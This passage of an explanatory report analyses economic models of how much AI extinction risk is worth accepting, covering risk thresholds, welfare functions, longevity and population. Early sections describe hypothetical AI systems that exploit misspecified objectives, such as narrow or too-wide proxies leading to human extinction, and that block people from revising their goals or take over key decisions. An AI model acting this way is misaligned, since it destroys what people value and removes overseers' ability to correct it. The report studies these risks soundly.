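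Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that a feature at its minimum isn't always a disaster. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's utility falls below any given level. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level. (Formally, for any utility level, the set of possible states with at least that utility must be closed and bounded.) The second is that at least one missing feature can fall low enough to bring utility below that level. Steeply diminishing returns help to produce the first condition, because the robot keeps giving up things that matter for gains that hardly matter.

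Jones's function has such diminishing returns. With γ = 2, raising consumption from 50 to 100 times today's level adds 0.01 to a flow utility of 6.98. An AI maximising that function would, if it could, give up everyone's leisure, privacy and friendships for that extra 0.01. The constant ū wouldn't prevent this, because although it represents the value of those things at today's level when the function is used in a calculation, it doesn't change if an AI with the function as its goal takes them away. It gives the AI a reason to keep people alive, but no reason to protect anything else about their lives.

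Growiec and Prettner apply this to extinction, calling it a "too narrow proxy". They divide the consumption that people need into two parts, C₁ and C₂, and suppose that the AI's goal includes only C₁. Providing C₂ uses resources and adds nothing to the goal, so the AI reduces it to the minimum, which is typically zero. If C₂ is fresh water, oxygen or a survivable temperature, everyone dies, though not necessarily immediately. The AI has to supply both, and the goal appears to work well, until the AI discovers how to provide C₁ without C₂.

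Their next case is a "too wide proxy", in which the goal includes something deadly, such as bacteria that are useful for making energy but kill people, or a new and addictive drug that produces bliss. So making a goal broader doesn't automatically make it safer. A modeller who adds pleasure to a welfare function because hedonists value it may get a better calculation, but adding pleasure to an AI's goal might lead the AI to produce the drug.

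Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two main remedies. In the first, the robot must keep every unmentioned feature at its starting level, so any gain in its goal is a real gain for the person. Jones's calculation assumes that everything inside ū stays as it is today, and this remedy would make that assumption true. But the robot would have to protect a long list of features that nobody has written down.

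In the second remedy, people keep revising the robot's goal. This fails if the robot may be wasteful, because it could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain before anyone reacts. The safest plan is then to switch it off immediately. If the robot wastes nothing, people can do better by always setting its goal to the features that currently bring the most benefit for the resources they use, and changing the goal when that list changes. The robot must change the world slowly enough for people to keep up, and it must not stop them from giving it a new goal. In theory, combining the two remedies can lead to the best possible outcome.

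These conditions are hard to meet for a technology that is attractive in growth models mainly because of its speed. In Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the AI has also already taken over the important decisions, and people can't correct a bad goal afterwards.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* is abstract, and the paper's NeurIPS 2020 meta-review noted doubts about how well its results apply to real systems. Nobody has built an AI that controls all the world's resources and optimises one fixed formula without limit, so the theorems are best read as a warning about what happens as a system gets closer to that description. The underlying problem is an old one in economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI's goal to a contract, which can never cover everything the two sides care about.

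*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that adding more items to the welfare function would be enough for a very capable AI. The paper examines how much information about people's preferences a fixed goal based only on outcomes would need before it was safe to pursue. The designer has to identify acceptable outcomes, but most particular outcomes will turn out to be unattainable, so the goal has to cover a huge number of them. In the paper's example of an AI that maintains software, describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe goal might need millions or billions of such descriptions.

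That estimate makes the strong assumption that learning how good one outcome is tells the AI nothing about any other. Real preferences have far more structure. Anyone who knows that people don't want one river poisoned can make a good guess about the next river. Marklund and colleagues relax the assumption by letting the AI generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, and argue that this helps little, but they still allow no learning from one group to another. Their numbers are therefore probably much too high. Their more general point, which doesn't depend on the numbers, is that people can repair a goal each time they notice something missing but can't list every omission in advance, and a more capable AI can exploit more of them. They also prove that a badly specified goal can still do some good if the AI pursuing it is weak enough.

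The planner in Jones's paper is weak in this sense. It chooses only how long to run AI, or whether to deploy it at all, and cannot turn anyone's friendships into consumption. Leaving a good out of the welfare function can therefore distort its choice only to the extent that deployment would change that good. An economist can reasonably use a consumption-only function for such a narrow choice if AI's other effects are small or counted separately, but it would be reckless to give a powerful AI the same function as its goal.

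## How does adding a good change the risk threshold and the best length of deployment?

When deployment would change a good such as health or leisure, the effect on the risk threshold depends on the size of the change and on where the good enters the welfare function. Two modellers could agree that better health would be worth $20,000 a year to the average American today, yet one could get a threshold twice as high as the other's because one puts health in the same term as consumption and the other multiplies the whole of utility by it.

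### One formula for the threshold

Suppose that every future year is as good as the next. Flow utility is u₀ for ever without AI and u₁ for ever with it. Let r₀ and r₁ be the effective discount rates in the two cases, meaning impatience minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. A constant flow of u, discounted at r for ever, adds up to u/r. Deployment is then just worth the risk when (1 − δ) × u₁/r₁ equals u₀/r₀, which gives

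1 − δ* = (u₀/u₁) × (r₁/r₀).

The left side is the lowest chance of survival at which deploying AI makes sense. If AI makes every year of life 10% better, the first ratio falls to 1/1.1 and the risk threshold is 9%. If AI instead lengthens life enough to divide the effective discount rate by 1.1, the risk threshold is also 9%. If it does both, the two ratios multiply and the risk threshold is 17%.

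Utility rises as consumption grows, but the formula still works if u₀ and u₁ are averages over all future years, with later years weighted less. In Jones's calibration with γ = 2, ordinary growth of 2% a year gives an average of 6.5, halfway between today's 6 and the ceiling of 7. Infinite consumption gives 7, so the threshold is 1 − 6.5/7, or 7.1%, as before.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom arrives at the same formula from a different starting point. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. That removes births from r. The simplest version of the model also has no impatience, so r is just the yearly mortality rate, m. With q for the quality of life, launching AI at once is better than never launching it if the risk is below

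1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If a successful launch doubled the quality of life and raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, the risk threshold would be 1 − (1/2) × (40/60), or about 67%.

### Four places for a new good

A modeller can add a good to utility, combine it with consumption, let it multiply all of utility, or let it change how long people live. To compare these options, suppose an improvement raises the average American's flow utility today from 6 to 6.5. At the rate at which people now trade small amounts, that half a unit is worth half a year's consumption, or about $20,000 a year. But because each further dollar matters less, consumption would have to double to do as much good.

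The table shows the risk threshold if AI brings both faster growth and this improvement, with the improvement immediate and permanent. It keeps Jones's γ = 2, v = 6 and 2% discounting. All the entries for an improved good are this report's own calculations.

| How the improvement enters | Utility with AI | Threshold with 10% growth | Threshold with infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 7 − 1/c | 4.9% | 7.1% |
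| Combined with consumption | 7 − 1/(2c) | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Added to utility | 7.5 − 1/c | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Multiplies all of utility | 1.083 × (7 − 1/c) | 12.2% | 14.3% |
| Lowers mortality from 1% to 0.85% | 7 − 1/c, for longer | 12.3% | 14.3% |

If the good is **combined with consumption**, it acts like extra consumption and can only bring people closer to the same ceiling of 7. The improvement is worth 0.5 today, 0.05 to people ten times as rich, 0.01 to people fifty times as rich, and nothing when consumption is infinite.

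Economists often treat leisure this way when γ is above 1. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) compares living standards across countries using consumption, leisure, length of life and inequality. Its main version adds a leisure term to log consumption. For higher curvature, it switches to a function in which working hours multiply the consumption term. With γ = 2, and ignoring a small adjustment for poor countries, utility is a constant minus A/c, where A is larger for people who work more. This causes no problem when comparing France with the United States, since both are far below the ceiling. In a model of AI with infinite consumption, A/c is zero, so people wouldn't care whether they worked 20 hours a week or 80.

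With log utility, doubling the value of consumption is the same as adding a constant to utility, because log(2c) = log 2 + log c.

If the good is **added to utility**, it raises the ceiling from 7 to 7.5. People gain the same half unit from it however rich they become.

If the good **multiplies the whole of utility**, it becomes more valuable as people get richer, because there is more utility to multiply. The half unit grows to 0.58 at the ceiling. Murphy and Topel (2005), in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, use this form for health improvements that make life better but not longer, such as a cure for migraine or relief from arthritis. They chose it to fit the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which counts a year in perfect health as a full year and a year in worse health as less.

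That choice causes two problems. QALY weights normally stop at 1, so someone whose health now rates 0.9 can gain at most 11% from perfect health. Most of the doubling in quality of life that Bostrom considers therefore has to come from something else. Multiplication also makes better health count as a loss when utility is negative, as it is for the poorest countries in Jones's formula. An 8% improvement in health would change their flow utility from −43 to −47.

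If the good **changes survival**, it lowers r₁. Murphy and Topel model better surgery and earlier detection of disease this way. Dividing the effective discount rate by 1.083 has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying utility by 1.083, apart from a small difference when consumption is still growing. Jones's halving of mortality is a much bigger change and takes the threshold with infinite consumption to 30%.

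The birth rate also enters r, with the opposite sign to the death rate, so raising births by half a percentage point a year would raise the threshold exactly as much as cutting deaths by half a percentage point. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a LessWrong post by harsimony (2024), finds that if AI raised population growth from 1% a year to 2%, the threshold would be 52%, and that fast enough population growth would justify almost any risk. The threshold falls to 36% if the post gives population diminishing returns, as Jones does for consumption, by letting welfare rise with the logarithm of population. With still sharper diminishing returns it falls to 8%, because extra people then add almost nothing to welfare and only the gain in consumption matters. Anyone who doubts that creating more people is as good as keeping existing ones alive would need to separate births from deaths before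 using r.

### Goods that AI leaves alone

A good added to utility doesn't move the risk threshold if the good stays at today's level, because ū already includes it. The same is true wherever the good enters the utility function, as long as the modeller still sets v from what people pay for safety. If the good multiplies utility, it does so by the same factor in both futures and cancels out of u₀/u₁.

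For a good combined with consumption, write utility as ū − 1/(ac), where a is the fixed contribution of the good. The value of a year of life today is then ūa − 1. Setting this to 6 makes ūa equal to 7, so utility is

(7 − 1/c)/a.

This is Jones's function divided by a constant, and the constant cancels too.

A good that improves equally with or without AI lowers the risk threshold. Suppose ordinary medicine would soon add one unit to everyone's flow utility, and AI would neither speed this up nor slow it down. If we treat the improvement as immediate, the threshold for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 6.3% (computed here). This is because AI offers the same benefit as before, but extinction would now destroy a better future.

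### What could tell the forms apart

Weitzman (2011), in *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, found the same problem in the economics of climate change. Most models reduce consumption by some percentage as the planet warms, so with γ = 2 the loss of utility shrinks as people get richer. The alternative is to subtract the harm from utility directly, so that it stays the same size however rich people become.

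Weitzman compared a version in which warming reduces consumption with one in which it reduces utility directly. He set both so that 2°C of warming is as bad as losing 2% of consumption today. Consumption then grows at 2% a year for 150 years, and people value future utility as much as present utility. To prevent 4°C of warming at the end of that period, people would give up 0.4% of today's consumption in the first version and 7.5% in the second. In the first version, they would give up 7.5% to prevent 18°C of warming.

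The two versions agree exactly at today's consumption, so asking people what they would pay now can't show which is right. Theory doesn't settle it either. *What Is the "Damages Function" for Global Warming* (Weitzman 2010) derives a more general function from two assumptions about risk aversion, and both versions are special cases of it. In Sterner and Persson's climate model, including a separate environmental good made a large difference. Weitzman points out that, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and γ = 2, this is mathematically the same as subtracting environmental harm from utility.

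One way to choose how a good enters the welfare function is to ask whether an extra dollar becomes more or less useful when that good improves. With γ = 2, an extra dollar is worth less to a healthier person if health is combined with consumption, and more if health multiplies all of utility. It is worth the same if health is added to the utility from consumption, in which case economists call the two goods separable.

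Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, add health to utility but call separability "a strong assumption" and say even the direction of the error is unclear. Illness might spoil most of the things people spend money on, but a sick person might get more out of a personal assistant or a comfortable hotel than a healthy one. Murphy and Topel multiply instead, which implies that people should spend less as their health declines in old age. They say this agrees with studies of spending over the life cycle. That is some evidence for their form, though old people may also spend less because they have stopped commuting or their children have left home.

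We can use working hours to test whether leisure is separable from consumption or combined with it. Suppose wages and consumption both double. With γ = 2, each dollar is worth a quarter as much as before, so an hour's work yields half as much utility. If leisure is separable, an hour off keeps its value, and people should work less. If leisure is combined with consumption, an hour off also loses half its value, so people have no reason to change their hours.

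Recent data fit the combined form better. In Jones and Klenow's data, Americans worked an average of 810 hours per person in 1984 and 889 in 2006, although income per person grew by 2.1% a year. French hours rose too. Part of the increase may come from people replacing housework with paid work, since Jones and Klenow count housework together with leisure. Incomes also rose by only about 60% over those 22 years, so the data are weak evidence of how much people fifty times as rich would work.

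Weitzman suggests combining warming with consumption if it mainly raises food prices and the demand for air conditioning, because money can make up for both, and subtracting it from utility if it mainly damages health or wildlife. By the same reasoning, a robot that does the laundry could be combined with consumption. Relief from chronic pain or the loss of a close friend should be separate, since it would be very odd if people stopped minding pain once they were rich enough.

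### A scale for everything else

If other goods are separable, one number can represent all of them. Let Δ be the change that AI makes to their total value, measured in years of today's average consumption per year of life. A Δ of 0.5 is the $20,000 improvement from before. Marginal utility today is 1, so Δ is also the increase in flow utility.

With Jones's γ = 2 and v = 6, total welfare per person is 325 without AI and 350 with infinite consumption. At a 2% discount rate, a permanent gain of Δ is worth Δ/0.02, or 50Δ. The threshold is therefore

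δ* = 1 − 325/(350 + 50Δ).

With γ = 3, the same steps give 1 − 316.7/(325 + 50Δ). The results for any Δ other than zero are computed here.

| Δ | Threshold, γ = 2 | Threshold, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | Don't deploy, even at no risk |
| −0.17 | 4.9% | 0% |
| 0 | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 15.6% |

Even a small loss of other goods can cancel the whole benefit of becoming infinitely rich. With γ = 2, a yearly loss worth half of annual consumption is enough, and a planner should refuse an AI that causes this loss even if the AI is perfectly safe. With γ = 3, 0.17 of annual consumption is enough.

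A large Δ is easier to understand by asking what share of all their consumption people would give up for it, because nobody could give up more than a year's consumption in a year. With γ = 2, giving up a third lowers an average American's welfare by 0.5 units, and giving up half lowers it by 1 unit. Halving mortality raises the threshold as much as a Δ of 2.33, which is as valuable today as avoiding a 70% cut in consumption. Reaching a threshold of 50% would take a Δ of 6, an improvement as large as the difference between being alive today and being dead (all computed here).

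The choice of curvature (γ) matters less when Δ is large. At Δ = 0, the threshold for γ = 2 is nearly three times that for γ = 3, but at Δ = 1 it is only a fifth higher. When γ is close to 1 (log utility), the imagined benefits of infinite consumption outweigh everything else, so with γ = 1.01, raising Δ from 0 to 1 moves the threshold only from 93.4% to 93.5% (computed here).

The value of a year of life still matters at every Δ. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, where a year of life is worth about 432 years of consumption, a Δ of 1 would raise the threshold only from 0.28% to 0.51%. They write that their cautious conclusion can be overturned "only if one allows for unbounded flow utility". This is true if AI improves only consumption. But if AI made every year of life twice as good by doubling the whole of utility, flow utility would still be bounded and their planner would accept a 50%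 risk. The meaning of "twice as good" is crucial because doubling utility in their model is a far larger improvement than adding something worth a year's consumption. The 0.51% and 50% thresholds are computed here.

### How long to run AI

Other goods can also change whether AI is worth starting. In Jones's simpler model, where all the growth and risk arrive at once, a log-utility planner who counts only consumption refuses an AI that brings 10% growth and a 2% extinction risk for each year of use. The first year's risk is as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% growth.

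Now suppose that each year of AI also permanently adds leisure worth 3% of consumption. This is a fast improvement, since Jones and Klenow value the whole difference between French and American working hours at about 8% of consumption. Neither benefit alone would be enough to justify deployment, but together they are worth 13%, so the planner starts deploying AI.

After T years, flow utility is 6 + 0.13T, and the planner chooses T to maximise

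e^(−0.02T) × (6 + 0.13T).

One more year adds 0.13 to utility, but the risk of extinction during that year lowers expected utility by 2% of its current level. The gain and the loss are equal when utility reaches 6.5, which takes 0.5/0.13, or 3.8 years. By then consumption is 47% higher and the extra leisure is worth another 12%, but the planner has accepted a 7.4% total risk of extinction for a 0.3% rise in expected welfare (all computed here).

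With γ = 2, the planner also starts, because the first year's costs and benefits are the same. The best length is 0.8 years if leisure is separable and 0.5 years if it is combined with consumption (computed here). The form of the function hardly matters for such a short deployment, since people don't have time to become much richer.

The example depends heavily on the assumption that the economy does not grow without AI. If the economy instead grew 2% a year whenever AI was off, and growth and risk unfolded over time with Jones's 2% discount rate, the log-utility planner would start AI only if the leisure gained from each year of it were worth more than 6% of consumption, rather than 2%. The 3% in the example would then not be enough (computed here).

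Losses of other goods shorten deployment in the same way. At a risk of 1% a year, Jones's log-utility planner runs AI for 40 years if only consumption counts. If each year of deployment also permanently removed other goods worth 2% of consumption, the best length would be 25 years, and at 3% it would be 14 years. At 4% the planner would never start, even though consumption would grow at 10% a year (computed here).

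## What changes when AI also lengthens life?

A permanent gain in leisure or health worth half a year's consumption raised Jones's threshold by six or seven percentage points. Longer life can raise the threshold from 5% to 29%, and to more than 90% if the planner hardly discounts the future. Part of the explanation comes from older research on why people should spend more of their money on staying alive as they get richer.

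### Why life gains value as people get richer

The share of US spending that goes on health care rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 years to 76.9. In 2007, Hall and Jones asked whether a country acting in its people's interests would choose to spend so much. In the simplest version of their model, lifetime welfare is life expectancy multiplied by flow utility. Money can go to consumption, which makes each year better, or to health care, which adds years. The best split is the one at which

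health spending ÷ other consumption = ε × v,

where ε is the percentage by which life lengthens when health spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a year of life, as before.

If ε is 0.03 and v is 6, health spending should be 18% of other consumption, or about 15% of the total. If consumption then doubles and γ is 2, v rises to 13 and health spending should be 28% of the total (computed here). The share rises because people who already have two cars gain little from a third, while an extra year of life gives them more time to enjoy everything they own.

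Hall and Jones's full model lets death rates vary with age. In most versions, the best share of GDP to spend on health exceeds 30% by 2050, with a range from 23% to 45% across versions. The 23% figure comes from nearly logarithmic utility, where the best share falls over time because the returns to medicine diminish faster than the returns to consumption. Even with this spending, life expectancy reaches only about 81.5 years by 2050, because in the oldest group a 10% increase in health spending lowers the death rate from causes other than accidents by only about 0.4%.

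The evidence for the underlying idea is mixed. Hall and Jones cite two studies in which the value of a statistical life grew about twice as fast as income, as γ = 2 predicts. Countries also tend to raise health spending more than proportionally with income. But within the United States, health spending rises much less than proportionally with a person's income. Hall and Jones reply that insurance limits people's choices and may hide the effect.

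If richer people should pay more to avoid dying, they should also be warier of technologies that might kill them. Jones (2016), in *Life and Growth*, argues that the best rate of consumption growth may therefore be well below the fastest possible. The 2010 draft starts with a simple model in which each generation chooses how fast to grow, and faster growth brings a higher death rate. If each extra 1% of growth brings a 0.1% chance of death, growth should stop once v reaches 10. With γ = 2 and v = 6 today, that happens when people are 57% richer. In Jones's later model, the planner switches off an AI that brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year at exactly the same point.

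In the draft's richer model, researchers can also work on ideas that save lives. Growth then slows, perhaps from 4% to 1%, but never stops. Jones (2013), in a summary also called *Life and Growth*, finds that consumption growth falls by between 20% and 60%, depending on the details. Research seems to have shifted in this direction already, since health's share of US research and development rose from about 7% in 1960 to more than 25% in 2006.

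An AI might cure most diseases, but it might also kill everyone. As people get richer, they want the cures more but are less willing to accept the risk of extinction.

### Halving the death rate

Jones argues that an AI capable of raising growth to 10% would surely also save lives, perhaps by curing cancer and heart disease. He assumes that the AI immediately and permanently cuts mortality from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

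The second column of the table is computed here. It shows what the longer lives would justify if the economy kept growing at 2%.

| γ | 10% growth only | Halved mortality only | Both | Halved mortality and infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 28% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 26% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 25% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, nearly all of the higher threshold comes from longer life. Jones told Stanford GSB Insights that the size of this jump was "the surprise".

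The curvature of the utility function strongly affects the growth-only thresholds but has little effect on the mortality-only ones, because longer lives are, in Jones's phrase, "in the same units" as extinction risk. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as utility nears its ceiling. Extinction and longer life both change how many years people live, and each of those years counts in full. Cutting mortality by half a percentage point lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so the entire future counts as much as 67 present years instead of 50. If every year were equally good, a planner would accept up to a 25% chance of losing the 67 years rather than take a certain 50.

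The value of a year of life, v, cancels out for the same reason. A high v makes extinction worse, but it makes the extra years better in the same proportion. This matters for Jones's dispute with Growiec and Prettner, whose very high v kept their baseline threshold down to 0.28%. If AI in their model also lowered the discount rate from 3% to 2.5%, that threshold would rise to about 17% (this report's calculation). Their planner would therefore accept almost as much extinction risk as Jones's in exchange for longer life, but much less in exchange for higher consumption.

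Someone who cares only about their own survival would reason in much the same way. Jones (2025), in slides for *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that each person dies from either cancer or AI, and only the total risk matters to them. At Jones's death rates, a person with an impatience of 1% a year and no interest in anyone else would also accept a 25% chance of dying today to halve their risk of death from then on (computed here).

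If AI brings only infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the highest extinction risk a planner would accept. If AI also halves mortality, discounting less raises that limit sharply. In Jones's example, the effective discount rate is 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future counts as much as 182 present years without AI and 2,000 with it. The planner would then accept a 91% risk of extinction whether γ is 2 or 3.

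That figure depends on a future in which humanity slowly dies out even without AI. If the planner has no impatience, Jones's numbers imply 0.45 births a year for every 100 people. With one death a year per 100, the population halves about every 126 years. Halving mortality almost stops the decline (computed here). Taking a large risk to save a dying species isn't so strange, but most people who discount the future lightly don't have that situation in mind.

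Jones anticipates part of this concern, noting that a fixed birth rate and a lower death rate make the population grow faster for ever. A second example avoids permanent population growth. The same number of people are born every year, each lives for a fixed number of years, every year is equally good, and the planner doesn't discount. Total welfare at any time is then proportional to

(1 − δ) × births per year × length of life × flow utility.

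Doubling the length of life doubles the number of people alive, so the planner would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. This is lower than 91%, but still high.

### How much longer could people live?

Jones assumes the halving of mortality rather than estimating it, and AI's achievements in medicine so far fall far short of that. One of the better results comes from a Swedish randomised trial of breast cancer screening in about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, with no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance.

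These results are about finding cancers, and it may take many years to learn how many deaths the screening prevents. Even a complete cure for breast cancer would have a small effect on overall mortality, since the disease causes only one or two in every hundred deaths in rich countries. A screening tool is little guide to an AI that could raise growth to 10% a year, which might do centuries' worth of medical research in a decade. But anyone who uses the 29% threshold has to believe in an AI that powerful, and also that biological limits wouldn't stop it from succeeding.

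The assumption is even stronger than it sounds. An adult's annual risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. Halving the risk at every age would give a 58-year-old about the same chance of dying as a 50-year-old has now, so it would add about eight years to life expectancy. To double life expectancy from 80 to 160 this way, AI would have to cut death rates at every age about a thousandfold (computed here). In Hall and Jones's data, US life expectancy grew by about 1.7 years per decade in the second half of the twentieth century. At that pace, gaining Jones's extra hundred years would take nearly 600 years.

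If AI lengthened lives in Jones's model by 10% (for example, from 80 years to 88) instead of doubling them, the threshold with γ = 2 and 10% growth would be 9.3% rather than 29% (computed here). That is still almost twice the growth-only figure, so longer life would matter even if AI achieved only a small part of what Jones assumes.

The quality of the added years matters too. Hall and Jones use survey-based estimates in which a year at age 20 is worth 0.94 of a year in the best health, and a year at 85 is worth 0.62. AI might double lifespans but leave people in the health of an 85-year-old for all the added years. If they would otherwise have spent their whole lives in the health of a 20-year-old, the 50% threshold in Jones's second example would fall to about 40% (computed here).

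But medicine probably couldn't keep people alive to 200 without slowing ageing, and slower ageing would also improve health. Hall and Jones estimate that a 65-year-old would give up 82% of their consumption to have the health of a 20-year-old. If AI could improve health that much, longer life would be only part of the benefit, and the threshold would be higher than Jones's.

Jones also assumes that a person's second century is worth as much as their first. It may be worth less, since people might run out of things they badly want to do. Hall and Jones consider a function in which lifetime welfare rises with a power of life expectancy, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. They find that this makes little difference to health spending. It does change how much extinction risk is worth accepting. If welfare rose with the square root of life expectancy, doubling lifespans would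 justify a risk of only 29% rather than 50% (computed here). There is no evidence yet on which version is closer to the truth, because nobody has lived that long.

### What medicine might do without the risk

The mammography system in the Swedish trial was useful and posed no extinction risk, so its benefits belong on both sides of the comparison. Jones instead credits AI with the entire fall in mortality, which assumes that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% for ever.

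Suppose instead that ordinary medicine, helped by safe and specialised AI, would halve mortality even without the risky AI. With γ = 2, infinite consumption then justifies a risk of only 6.1%, and 10% growth justifies 4.3%. Both figures are slightly lower than if mortality stayed at 1%. Any good that improves equally with or without the risky AI lowers the justified risk in the same way.

More realistically, risky AI would halve mortality sooner than medicine would without it. The next table, also computed here, assumes that the AI halves mortality immediately and raises growth to 10%.

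| When medicine would halve mortality without the risky AI | Threshold, γ = 2 |
|---|---|
| Never | 29% |
| After 50 years | 20% |
| After 20 years | 12% |
| After 10 years | 9% |
| Immediately | 4.3% |

A planner therefore needs to forecast medical progress both with and without the risky AI. If specialised systems could deliver most of the expected progress within 20 years, the case for a large gamble mostly disappears, at least for a planner who counts all generations. A person of 80, however, would probably not live long enough to benefit.

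### Longer lives or more lives?

The planner in Jones's model is a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare and so prefers a larger population if the extra lives are good. Houlden (2024), in a commentary on *The AI Dilemma*, traces the high thresholds to this view. Extra consumption adds less and less welfare, whereas each extra person counts as much as the last.

Houlden shows what follows in Jones's simpler model, where society chooses how many years to run AI. If the population grows at rate n while AI is running, the planner subtracts n from the yearly extinction risk and otherwise follows the same rule as before:

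v(c) = g/(δ − n).

With a yearly extinction risk of 1%, growth of 10% and γ = 2, the planner runs AI for 4.5 years if there is no population growth. If each year of AI also adds 0.5% to the population, the planner behaves as though the risk were 0.5% and runs AI for 11 years. The actual risk is still 1% a year, so running AI for longer raises the total risk of extinction from about 4% to 10% (computed here). If AI adds 1% a year to the population, the planner never switches it off.

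Longer lives don't necessarily mean more people, however. People who expect to live to 200 might have children later or have fewer, and a crowded country might encourage them to. If the birth rate fell by the same half a percentage point as the death rate, the effective discount rate in Jones's main model would stay at 2%. The threshold for γ = 2 and 10% growth would then be 4.9%, the same as if AI had not improved health (computed here).

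In Jones's second example, lifespans double and the number of births halves, so as many people are alive as before, and each year of life is as good as before. A total utilitarian who doesn't discount again sees no improvement, because on this view one 200-year life is worth as much as two consecutive 100-year lives. They would therefore accept no extinction risk in exchange for the longer lifespans.

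This is hard to accept as an account of why death is bad. We don't usually console someone dying of cancer by telling them that a baby will take their place. A total utilitarian could reply that the baby's life matters as much as the patient's, and that a society of very long-lived people would leave little room for new ones. But then longer life helps justify extinction risk only by making the population larger, which AI might also do by making it easier to raise children. On a person-affecting view, by contrast, the people now alive gain from living longer whatever happens to births, and Bostrom's model of when to launch AI starts from their life expectancy.

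### One death at a time, or everyone at once

To compare longer lives with extinction, the model also has to treat a 10% chance of everyone dying as equivalent to 10% of people dying. Markus Academy (2023), in notes on a talk by Jones, points out that a total utilitarian would do this, but Jones accepts that many people would not.

Evolutionary theory offers one reason why people might disagree. Imagine a species in which 10% of the animals die young in every generation, and the survivors have enough offspring to replace them. In a second species, each generation has a 10% chance that every animal dies young, and otherwise none do. An individual faces the same danger in both. After 50 generations the first species still exists, but the second has only about a 0.5% chance of having survived (computed here). The economists Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson concluded in 2010 that evolution should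 favour a stronger aversion to shared risks than to individual ones.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, work out how this affects discounting. In their model, the only reasons to discount the future are each person's yearly chance m of dying and humanity's yearly chance M of extinction. A selfish person discounts for both risks in the same way, since either would kill them. A planner who cares about all generations also counts births, which can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. If births exactly replace deaths, only M remains in the planner's discount rate.

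They also consider the point of view of a gene. A child carries only about half of a parent's genes, so one birth does not fully make up for one death. On this view, individual deaths still matter when the population is constant, but less than extinction does.

So the phrase "in the same units" is right for a selfish person, and for Jones's planner as long as births don't respond to deaths. If births adjust to keep the population constant, the planner gains nothing from fewer individual deaths but still loses everything from extinction. This restates the previous section's result on births, and it is a more serious difficulty for Jones than the evolutionary argument, which may explain why people fear shared risks more but doesn't show that they should.

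Even a strong extra aversion to extinction wouldn't by itself cancel the benefit of longer life. If extinction were twice as bad as all the individual deaths added together, the 29% threshold would fall to 14.5% (computed here), still about three times the growth-only figure.

### Dangers that last

In Jones's second model, AI threatens humanity only once, at deployment. If humanity survives, death rates stay low for ever. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner ask what happens if AI also changes the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. AI might reduce this risk by designing vaccines, enforcing nuclear disarmament or helping people settle other planets. It might also increase the risk by designing deadly pathogens or making nuclear war more likely. They say it is not clear in advance which effect would be larger.

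A small yearly extinction risk is enough to undo the benefit of longer life, because it raises the effective discount rate just as mortality does. Suppose AI halves mortality and raises growth to 10%, but also permanently adds to the yearly risk of extinction. With γ = 2, an added risk of 0.25% a year lowers the highest one-time extinction risk the planner should accept from 29% to 17%. An added 0.5% a year cancels the reduction in mortality and returns this threshold to 4.9%. At about 0.6% a year, the planner should refuse the AI even if deploying it carries no immediate risk (all figures computed here).

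Unavoidable dangers also make longer life less valuable. If humanity faced an extra 1% chance of extinction every year with or without AI, fewer people would survive into their second century, and the threshold would fall from 29% to 22% (computed here). *The Paradox of Doom* concludes from the same mechanism that people who come to believe extinction is likely have less reason to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction, unless they also believe that a particular measure would work.

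Growiec and Prettner add that AI has little background extinction risk to remove. Counting only natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, they expect humanity to last at least a few hundred thousand years. Nuclear and biological weapons might shorten that by a factor of ten or a hundred. If humanity's expected survival time is 3,000 years, the pessimistic end of that range, the yearly risk is about 0.03%. Eliminating it would raise Jones's growth-only threshold from 4.9% to about 6.5% (computed here).

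This argument undermines the hope that AI will offset its own risk by protecting humanity from other catastrophes. But it doesn't apply to Jones's model, in which AI reduces ordinary deaths from illness and old age. Those kill about 1% of people every year in the model, about thirty times the background risk of extinction even on the pessimistic estimate, so AI has far more risk to reduce.

Growiec and Prettner's worry about new dangers is a better reply. They think that AI without guaranteed alignment would probably reduce humanity's expected lifespan to only decades. An expected lifespan of 50 years would mean a risk of 2% a year, more than three times what Jones's planner could accept in exchange for halved mortality and 10% growth. Their estimate is no more certain than the expert guesses about extinction, but a planner would need good evidence that the lasting risk is well below half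 a percent a year before using the 29% threshold.

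## When should AI be launched if the health and lives of people now alive are counted?

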